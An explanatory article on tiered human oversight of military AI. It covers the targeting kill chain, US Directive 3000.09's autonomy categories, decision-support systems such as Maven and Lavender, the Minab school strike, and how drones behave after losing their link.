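# Tiered human oversight of military AI: advice, limited control and the decision to use lethal force

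## How a strike decision is made, and what people and machines do in it

Under tiered human oversight of military artificial intelligence (AI), armed forces give a system more or less authority depending on the job it does. In the advisory tier, AI analyses data or recommends an action but controls no weapon or vehicle. In the limited-control tier, it operates a platform, such as a drone or an uncrewed boat, within limits that people have set on target, place, time and action. In this model, a human makes the force decision, which sits above both tiers and authorises forces to attack a particular target with lethal force.

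The model combines military directives, draft laws, safety standards and scholarly proposals, and no single document sets out all of it. The central directive is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The draft laws include the rules covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The safety standards include Military Standard 882E, a US system safety standard that the Directive applies to autonomous weapons.

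Among the scholarly proposals, Annett and Giordano's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), from the US National Defense University, comes close to the model as a whole. They would give AI more latitude in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval wherever it designates or engages a target. They also insist that autonomy belongs to particular functions, not to a whole system. A drone that navigates by itself but fires only on a person's order is autonomous in navigation but not in firing, so a single machine can operate at more than one level.

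### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a surveillance drone flying along a road films a mobile missile launcher under some trees. Nobody had planned for this target. If staff had known of it days earlier, they would have put it through deliberate targeting, the slower process for targets that fit into a plan. Defense One (2026) lists the people in that process. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders for units.

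The launcher may be gone in an hour, so it falls under dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain". NATO (2016) uses nearly the same list, with an extra "exploit" step before "assess".

Finding, or detection, begins with commanders setting priorities among targets and staff planning where the sensors should look. Software can then do much of the searching. When the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its flagship AI programme, in 2017, analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In this case an image-recognition program marks the launcher. An analyst looks at the picture and either discards it or nominates the object for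 further investigation.

In the fix step, staff work out what the object is and locate it precisely enough to hit it. Software can match the drone's image against radar returns and intercepted signals. An officer decides whether to pull other sensors off their scheduled work for a closer look. Someone must also positively identify the object, which may involve visual recognition, electronic signals or the transponder systems that distinguish friend from foe. The Air Force considers this judgment crucial to having a valid target.

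The launcher then drives off. Tracking software can keep it in view and hand it from one sensor to the next, while people choose which sensors to divert to it. If they lose it, they have to fix its position again, and may have to find it again first.

The target step can take longest. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage (the incidental harm to civilians and their property), and check the strike against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Software can do much of the work of matching weapons to targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven. In them, a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the available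 aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can then order the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials publicly said Maven was used to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

The decision to use force is also made in the target step, when someone with the authority to approve the attack does so. The joint force commander may delegate authority over urgent targets to the air commander, who may pass it down to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. For strikes already in the day's plan, authority to engage normally sits with the crew operating the weapon, once the joint force commander has approved the mission. Several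 people are therefore often involved in the decision, and the person who fires the weapon may be carrying out a decision that others made hours before.

To engage a target, staff confirm that it is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. After release, a guided missile may steer itself to its target. A drone in the limited-control tier might fly the whole route by itself but not be authorized to choose a different target when it arrives.

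In the assess step, sensors record the results of the attack. Software can compare images from before and after, and a person judges whether the attack worked and whether to recommend another, which would need a separate decision to use force.

Real strikes are less orderly than this. An armed drone that spots its own target may complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and its crew may attack without a lengthy approval process. Not every army runs each strike through an air operations centre. According to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), hitting one target with one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. The team includes a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

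### Why grade authority at all

Errors along this chain differ in how much harm they do, whether anyone can reverse them, and how long people have to catch them. A false detection wastes a minute of an analyst's time, provided that someone notices it in the fix step. A navigation error may destroy a drone. A missile that hits a family's lorry because software misidentified it as a launcher kills people, and in the last seconds of flight there may be no time to intervene. It makes sense to tolerate machine errors that do little harm and can be corrected, but to require a human decision where an error would do serious harm that can't be undone.

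This argument depends on somebody catching the early errors. A wrong label that goes unchecked from the find step to the target step is as deadly as a wrong decision at the end, even though the software that produced it only gave advice. Speed makes errors harder to catch. The Air Force warns that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because staff have less time for detailed coordination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Such a reduction leaves far fewer people who could notice an error.

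### Rules of engagement and the law

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher must follow the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where, against whom and how the military may use force. They combine national policy, the needs of the mission and the law, and military lawyers help draft them. They can be stricter than the law. For instance, a commander might require visual confirmation of every vehicle, or reserve strikes near a border for a higher headquarters. No-strike lists can also be stricter than the law. According to a note to NATO's targeting doctrine, an entity may be on the list because of policy alone, so attacking it would not always violate the law.

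These orders rest on three duties in the law of war, codified in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. In the example, this duty matters most at the fix step, where someone has to establish that the vehicle is a launcher and not a lorry carrying pipes.

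Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Even if the launcher is a lawful target, attacking it may be forbidden while it stands beside a crowded clinic. Software can estimate how many people are in the clinic. Whether their deaths would be "excessive" is a different kind of question, with no agreed unit of measurement. In their essay, Annett and Giordano claim that only human reasoning can answer it, but they offer no test of this claim.

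Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce incidental harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend matters a great deal for machines, because it presupposes that a person or machine can still notice a change after approval and act on it.

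### The Directive's definitions and the "loop"

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a weapon's technical sophistication has little to do with its category.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The weapon may still track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and home in on the target, so long as the operator chooses the target. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

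An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapon systems are a subset designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The 2012 version used the term "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 text drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is essentially the same.

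Public debate mostly describes the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Directive doesn't use these phrases, but the Congressional Research Service matches them to the Directive's categories roughly as follows.

| Category in the Directive | Who or what selects the target | Operator's role after activation | Popular phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; may be none after launch | Human in the loop |
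| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can watch and stop an engagement | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | None needed | Human out of the loop |

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" can mislead readers about how much control a person has. A fire-and-forget missile has a human "in the loop", even though nobody may be able to stop it after launch. A person supervising a gun that picks its own targets is only "on the loop" but can halt it at any moment.

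US policy does not require a human in the loop, and it is a more common mistake to think that it does. Defense One, for example, reported in March 2026 that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. The Directive has no such rule. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states explicitly that the requirement does not amount to a human in the loop. Many autonomous weapons need senior approval, but the Directive bans none of them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 reissue, told reporters as much.

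Senior officers make stronger promises than those in the Directive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran campaign that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. This is a commander's account of how the force operates.

The definitions also leave some cases unclear. A "specific target group" is a discrete set, such as one formation of tanks, not a general class, such as a model of tank. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), imagines a swarm of drones sent against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

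Tan also raises the problem that some weapons can do more than their users let them. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to let it act by itself. The Directive partly addresses this problem by applying its rules on who must approve autonomous weapons to any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

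Bondar and Mande argue that software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones to them could itself "select and engage" in the Directive's sense, even if every drone it commands only carries out orders. They want the definition to cover such software, and they hoped to see this change in the rewrite of the Directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026. No text of the rewrite had become public by early December. The 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on the usual reading it does not cover standalone software that ranks targets for an officer. It also does not cover the people who rely on that software until they use a weapon that the Directive covers.

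## Systems that analyse and advise

Software that ranks targets or drafts plans but does not fire weapons falls outside Directive 3000.09 and belongs to the advisory tier. Such software is usually called a decision-support system, and it helps commanders and staff understand a situation or choose a course of action. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the long debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed these systems, though they may matter more to how militaries use force.

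*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military systems that analyse and advise to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can handle drone video or intercepted phone calls, but it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

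### From sensor feeds to a recommendation

Suppose staff are again looking for the missile launcher under the trees. The system takes in live drone video, radar returns and intercepted signals. It also uses stored records, such as maps, old intelligence reports, the no-strike list and a database of known military sites. The records matter as much as the live data, because a wrong entry will pass through every later step unless someone checks it against newer information.

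Next, an image-recognition model detects and marks objects in the video and gives each a label and a score. Somebody has to choose the score at which the system alerts an analyst. A lower threshold misses fewer launchers but produces more false alarms.

Data fusion then matches the detection with other data from the same place and time, such as a radar track or a radio signal. Agreement between sources makes a detection more credible only if the sources are independent. If the database lists the site as a missile base because an analyst once misread a similar picture, a match between the new picture and the database provides no further evidence that the site is a missile base.

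The system ranks the results by criteria that people chose earlier, such as the target's value, how soon it may move and which weapons can reach it. Finally, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) can condense the file into a briefing or answer an officer's questions about it. The output is a target nomination or a proposed course of action.

Palantir, the US company that makes the Maven Smart System, also sells MetaConstellation, which covers much of this chain. Palantir says MetaConstellation merges satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data with social media posts, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and takes questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues relay this account with some caution.

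Language models are the newest part of these systems and the least tested for this work. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues more broadly that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. If a detection model mistakes a lorry for a launcher, an analyst can see the error in the picture, but a language model can present its errors in fluent prose. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that commanders are more likely to accept false analysis when it sounds persuasive.

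### Describing a scene and nominating a target

Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with separate problems. A system that processes intelligence might report that a vehicle with a long tube is parked at a certain grid reference, while one that nominates targets might recommend striking that launcher next. The difference matters for deciding how much checking each use needs.

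A nomination adds to the description the judgments that the object belongs to a class worth attacking and that it deserves attention before other objects. Commanders or developers made those judgments when they set the criteria, possibly months earlier and for thousands of cases at once. The reviewing officer still formally decides whether to use force, but the nomination influences that decision by changing the officer's task. A description leaves the officer to work out what the object is and whether it matters, whereas a nomination makes the officer more likely to look for a reason to refuse it. If the officer finds none in the time available, the strike goes ahead.

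The line between describing and recommending is blurry in practice. Labelling an object a "launcher" rather than a "vehicle" comes closer to recommending it as a target, and the order of even a plain list can suggest priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model made by the US company Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A point of interest is formally a description, but in a targeting office it may also be the first step towards nominating a target.

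### Why armed forces start with advice

The main argument for using AI here first is that sensors collect far more data than people can look at, a problem Good Morning America described as "more data than eyeballs". Analysts can't exercise judgment about video they never see. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

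A person also decides whether to act on the output, so a mislabelled water tank may waste only an analyst's time. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told the same outlet that the most important question is whether AI helps people run the kill chain or runs it for them. On this view, the advisory tier is safe because the system can't complete the chain by itself.

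The published accuracy figures show how much depends on that person. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are more than two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish missing a real tank from reporting one that isn't there. At that accuracy, Maven was a poor substitute for an analyst, but it could still be useful for deciding which pictures the analyst should look at.

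### Use in Iraq, Iran and Ukraine

Central Command first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then its chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped find targets for US air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, whom the monitoring group Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Although an algorithm helped find targets that month, this does not show that it caused his death.

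In the Iran war, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says the software synthesises intelligence, helps to prioritise targets, and builds strike packages (the combinations of aircraft and weapons sent on an attack). The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

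It is much less clear how many of those targets AI proposed. The Decoder wrote that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the New York Times account. Both could be right if "suggested" meant that the model helped to sort or summarise targets already on a list. Many of them probably were on a list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military's AI is mostly meant for finding unknown or moving targets, and it isn't needed to find a fixed base that analysts identified years ago.

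Ukraine has used a wider mix of tools. The US company Clearview AI offered Ukraine its facial-recognition system, according to Wood and colleagues. The company claims to hold 10 billion images, 2 billion from Russian social media, but the system's reliability remains unclear. Some Ukrainians who work with drones doubt that software can find targets well enough by itself. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half the targets because the enemy camouflages the rest.

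### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems have drawn the most criticism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) classes the Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems that analyse large intelligence datasets and help to generate strike decisions in Gaza. According to press reports, the Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender proposes people it marks as suspected militants.

The best-known figure for output comes from a former Israeli chief of staff. He said that one system, generally taken to be the Gospel, could produce around 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year, Tech Brew reported. That is about 700 times the earlier rate, but he was praising the system and had no motive to understate its output.

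The figures for Lavender come from critics. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, based on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported about 20 seconds of review for each target and an accepted error rate of 10%. According to Abraham's sources, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes the investigation's conclusion that the system "pushed aside" the human role in deciding who was a militant, and Common Dreams (2026) quoted an expert repeating both figures during the Iran war. If both figures are right, one officer could approve a list of 1,000 people in under six hours, and about 100 of them would not be militants.

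The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian that month. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

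The statement describes the rules, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did under pressure, so both could be accurate. Neither side disputes that a person approved each strike. They disagree about how much that approval involved, and nobody outside the military has the records that would settle it.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor's revised figure is 156.

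The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base and had once been part of it. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was put up, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted blue and pink. By February 2026 the building was recognisable as a school in open satellite imagery. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still marked it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from those data without checking them against newer imagery.

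American responsibility is well supported, but the United States has not formally acknowledged it. Two US officials told The Intercept (2026) in March that the military had preliminarily blamed an American "targeting error". Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

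News reports based on unnamed sources differ on why nobody corrected the outdated record. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not share data. CNN, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, reported that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The New York Times adds that Iran's navy, to which the site had been linked, was not historically a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies, since better software might have delivered the analyst's note but would not have helped if people had decided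 to ignore the alerts.

AI's role is the least certain element. Maven supported the opening bombardment, which included this strike, and investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. According to O'Connor, some media reports cite over-reliance on AI. Semafor's sources blame people instead, and Semafor describes the target as a known, fixed site, which makes it less likely that an algorithm discovered it. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, mislabelled it or moved it up the list. It would be equally premature to rule out a role for the software, because a system that collects targets and speeds up planning can carry an old error into a strike.

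### How advice can settle the outcome

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission apparently hosted the hearing. Its notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists speakers from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, along with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. The witnesses' concern casts doubt on the main assumption behind the advisory tier, that software is low-risk if it can't fire.

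The number of wrong targets approved equals the number of nominations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a tenth of nominations are wrong and careful reviewers catch nine in ten of those. At 50 nominations a year, one wrong target is approved every two years. At 100 a day, one is approved every day, even though the software and reviewers are just as accurate. If hurried reviewers catch only half, five are approved every day. The error and detection rates are invented, but the two volumes are those reported for Israel.

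Speed is harder to judge from public figures. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to consider each one, because many work in parallel and staff may have prepared a fixed target weeks before. Feldstein nonetheless told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the likely result as procedural judgment, in which the officer still signs the approval but has not been able to question what is being approved. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are relevant to how often this happens.

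Framing can influence a decision even when there is plenty of time. A screen that reads "launcher, 92%, aircraft six minutes away" invites a different response from one that reads "vehicle, three possible types, site last checked in 2016", though both could describe the same object. Tech Policy Press also warns of action bias, a tendency to act rather than wait, and of military interfaces that resemble video games. Ranking matters too. If software ranks 2,000 objects and staff have time to review only the top 40, the ranking in effect determines which 1,960 they will not consider, and no reviewer can see this from a single file.

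A decision-support system is safer than an autonomous weapon in that it always leaves room for a person to refuse, whereas an autonomous weapon may leave nobody able to stop a wrong attack after activation. But a decision-support system may be more dangerous in another respect, because the same flaw can affect every target in a campaign, while an autonomous weapon carries a limited number of munitions and operates in one area for a limited time. Feldstein warns that when systems do much of the work of integrating intelligence, a small design flaw can lead to "outsized problems".

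US rules are stricter for the weapon than for software that only recommends, since the Directive's senior approval requirement has no equivalent for such software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. That wording would cover the planning and target-development tools that a definition based on selecting and engaging targets leaves out.

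Advice is not always as dangerous as unsupervised fire. A program that counts vehicles on a road is low-risk when an analyst has an hour to check the count. But the label "advisory" also covers a program that sends an officer 100 names a day. The risk depends on how many outputs each reviewer handles, how long the review takes, and whether the reviewer has any information that did not come from the same system.

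### Whether better information spares civilians

Supporters reply, with good reason, that people without AI also kill civilians by mistake, often because they lack information or can't absorb what they have. O'Connor cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. A system that sorted the data better might have helped the crew.

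Minab also supports this reply. The facts that would have saved the school were available in satellite pictures, in an analyst's note and, according to a Reuters finding that Semafor cites, in Iranian business listings. Comparing a long target list with sources like these is tedious work that software does well. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the authoritative databases it draws on, so a person has to act on each flag. If CNN's sources are right, people received alerts before the Minab strike and ignored them.

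There is evidence that better information could have prevented particular deaths, but not yet that AI has reduced civilian harm overall. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can lead to the same error faster. He thinks the tools could do better but says militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

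Lewis also argues that an armed force can't know whether its tools make things better or worse unless it assesses the effects afterwards. The United States has been losing some of its capacity to make these assessments. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that an Inspector General found the Pentagon had begun to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, although the law requires it to keep one.

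## Platforms that act within limits set by people

In the limited-control tier, software operates the aircraft or boat rather than advising a crew that does. People control the platform largely by deciding, before it sets off, what it may do.

### Turning an order into machine limits

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone after a missile launcher on a road. The drone must find it before 16:00, stay east of a river, and ask before attacking anything near a village. Staff have to turn these orders into values that the drone's computer can compare with its sensor readings.

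| Part of the order | What staff load into the drone | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | A boundary on the map, with height limits | False position data lead the drone across the boundary |
| Time window | A start and an end time | The scene changes before the window closes |
| Target list | Stored signatures or a trained model, with a minimum match score | A lorry scores as highly as a launcher |
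| Permitted actions | Search, follow and film, but release a weapon only on command | A wrong setting permits another action |
| Events that require a person's answer | A low match score, people near the target, doubtful position data | The link is down and nobody can answer |

Limits like these are older than modern AI. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS. It could fly 70 miles, search a "kill box" of 62 square miles, and attack only objects that matched a stored library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially with a larger box or a longer search. A data link would have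 let the weapon check with an operator, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

If a target moves at speed *v* during a delay *t*, it can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search. If bystanders are spread evenly, the number inside the circle also quadruples.

The 2023 Directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the earlier version limited only time. He concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the Directive sets no maximum, so a very long time frame and a very large area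 could comply if the commander intended them.

Air-defence forces have long used a simpler graded scheme. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. "Tight" and "free" differ in how crews treat an unidentified aircraft, and a commander can switch between them as friendly aircraft enter and leave the area.

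Software can easily follow such a setting. The Patriot air-defence system and Aegis on US warships have had automatic modes since the 1980s for raids too large for human crews to handle, and CNAS notes that both can return quickly to human control. But the setting doesn't help the system identify targets. If the system labels an airliner as hostile, "weapons tight" allows it to fire. Even "weapons hold" has an exception for self-defence, which is much harder to code than a boundary on a map.

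### Rules that need interpretation

Software applies the rule "stay inside this box" by comparing the drone's position with a boundary. Engineers can test this over thousands of simulated flights, because everyone can agree afterwards whether the drone stayed inside. The rule depends on good position data, which jamming and false satellite signals can corrupt. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays the defence ministry's account of one remedy, in which drones match roads, rivers and the shape of the land against stored satellite images.

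US forces use the term "hostile intent" for a threat of imminent force. A pickup truck speeding towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour, and its speed and heading could be the same in both cases. Soldiers judge the driver's purpose from what happened on that road that morning, who normally uses it, and how the driver reacts to a warning, much of which is outside a drone camera's view.

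Surrender raises similar problems. The First Additional Protocol protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Software can detect raised hands, but it has much less evidence of intent when a wounded soldier can't raise them, or when a crew climbs out of a damaged tank and walks towards another vehicle.

Orders allow soldiers to shoot in self-defence under uncertainty because they may be killed if they wait. Most of this justification disappears for an uncrewed boat unless it is protecting people. US policy nevertheless exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment. Scharre notes that the policy limits the exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks for bases and crewed ships, but not for uncrewed platforms.

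Recent AI models can describe a scene and argue about what it means, so software can produce answers to these questions, but the answers are hard to check. To test a detector of hostile intent, engineers would need many cases with agreed answers, and experienced officers and lawyers would disagree about the hard ones. An enemy could also learn which cues the software uses and imitate or avoid them.

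A partial solution is to let the drone use cues such as raised hands to stop an attack, but never to authorise one. If it detected raised hands, it would break off and call its operator. Errors would then mostly lead to missed targets, although some fighters would raise their hands just to get away.

### When the drone loses its link

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. Wood and colleagues distinguish two uses of this "last mile" autonomy. Some weapons make the final choice of target within limits people set in advance. With others, a person flies the weapon, and the software takes over only if the link fails. The next case is of the second kind.

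An operator watching a drone's video sees two similar military lorries and marks the one carrying a launcher. The software records the lorry's appearance, position and speed. Jamming cuts the link when the drone is 800 metres from the lorry. So far, a person has selected the target and the software is only steering. In each new video frame, the software predicts where the lorry should be and searches nearby for the best match.

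When a marked lorry drives behind another, the match score drops and the camera shows one vehicle instead of two. The designers must have decided in advance how the platform will respond.

If the drone continues, it flies towards the best match, which is now the lorry in front. If it hits that lorry, it has attacked something nobody selected, which is an "unintended engagement" under the Directive. If the designers deliberately let the software accept any similar lorry, they have built a weapon that selects targets by type once the link is gone, even if it is described in its manual as semi-autonomous.

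A drone may have to wait, circling until the lorry its operator marked reappears. The operator chose the target, but the software judges whether the lorry that reappears is the same one. If that judgment is right four times in five, one attack in five hits a lorry that nobody chose. The lorry may also move after the operator approves the attack, for example from beside a wood to outside a clinic three minutes later. Waiting therefore needs to be limited to a short time and a small area.

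If the drone aborts, it flies home or lands on open ground. It does not attack, so it does not replace a person's choice of target. The force loses the target and perhaps the drone, and the enemy learns that jamming works. An armed drone that comes down in the wrong place can also hurt someone.

The Department of Defense's 2012 Directive addressed this situation by requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after losing communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone could have continued against the marked lorry but not switched to the other. The 2023 text drops that sentence, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon by the operator's selection and still requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or request operator input. With the link down it can't request input,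 so it should stop. But the limits named are time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and whether losing sight of the right lorry breaches one of them is open to interpretation.

Reports differ on how well the targeting software works. According to Wood and colleagues, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones advertises precise targeting even when communication is lost or the target is moving. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. A vehicle hidden behind a similar one is harder for the software to handle.

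Wood and colleagues also question the training of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that these frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 carefully chosen pictures hold far more variety than a few hours of continuous film. Results from tests on hidden, damaged and disguised vehicles would be more informative than either the frame count or the hours of video.

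### What counts as a "specific target group"

When an operator selects a group instead of a single target, the software gets some choice within the group. The term for such a group had caused considerable confusion. The 2023 Directive defines it to include one formation of tanks but not every tank of a particular model, and Scharre considers this definition the Directive's most significant clarification.

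The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, fits the definition well. It glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called "skeets", each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. A person chooses the group, but not which skeet hits which tank. The skeets strike within seconds, over an area of roughly 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS does not fit the definition, because it would have attacked any launcher in its box that matched the library, including launchers that nobody knew were there. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and homes in on enemy radar emissions, is arguably autonomous for the same reason, as Just Security notes.

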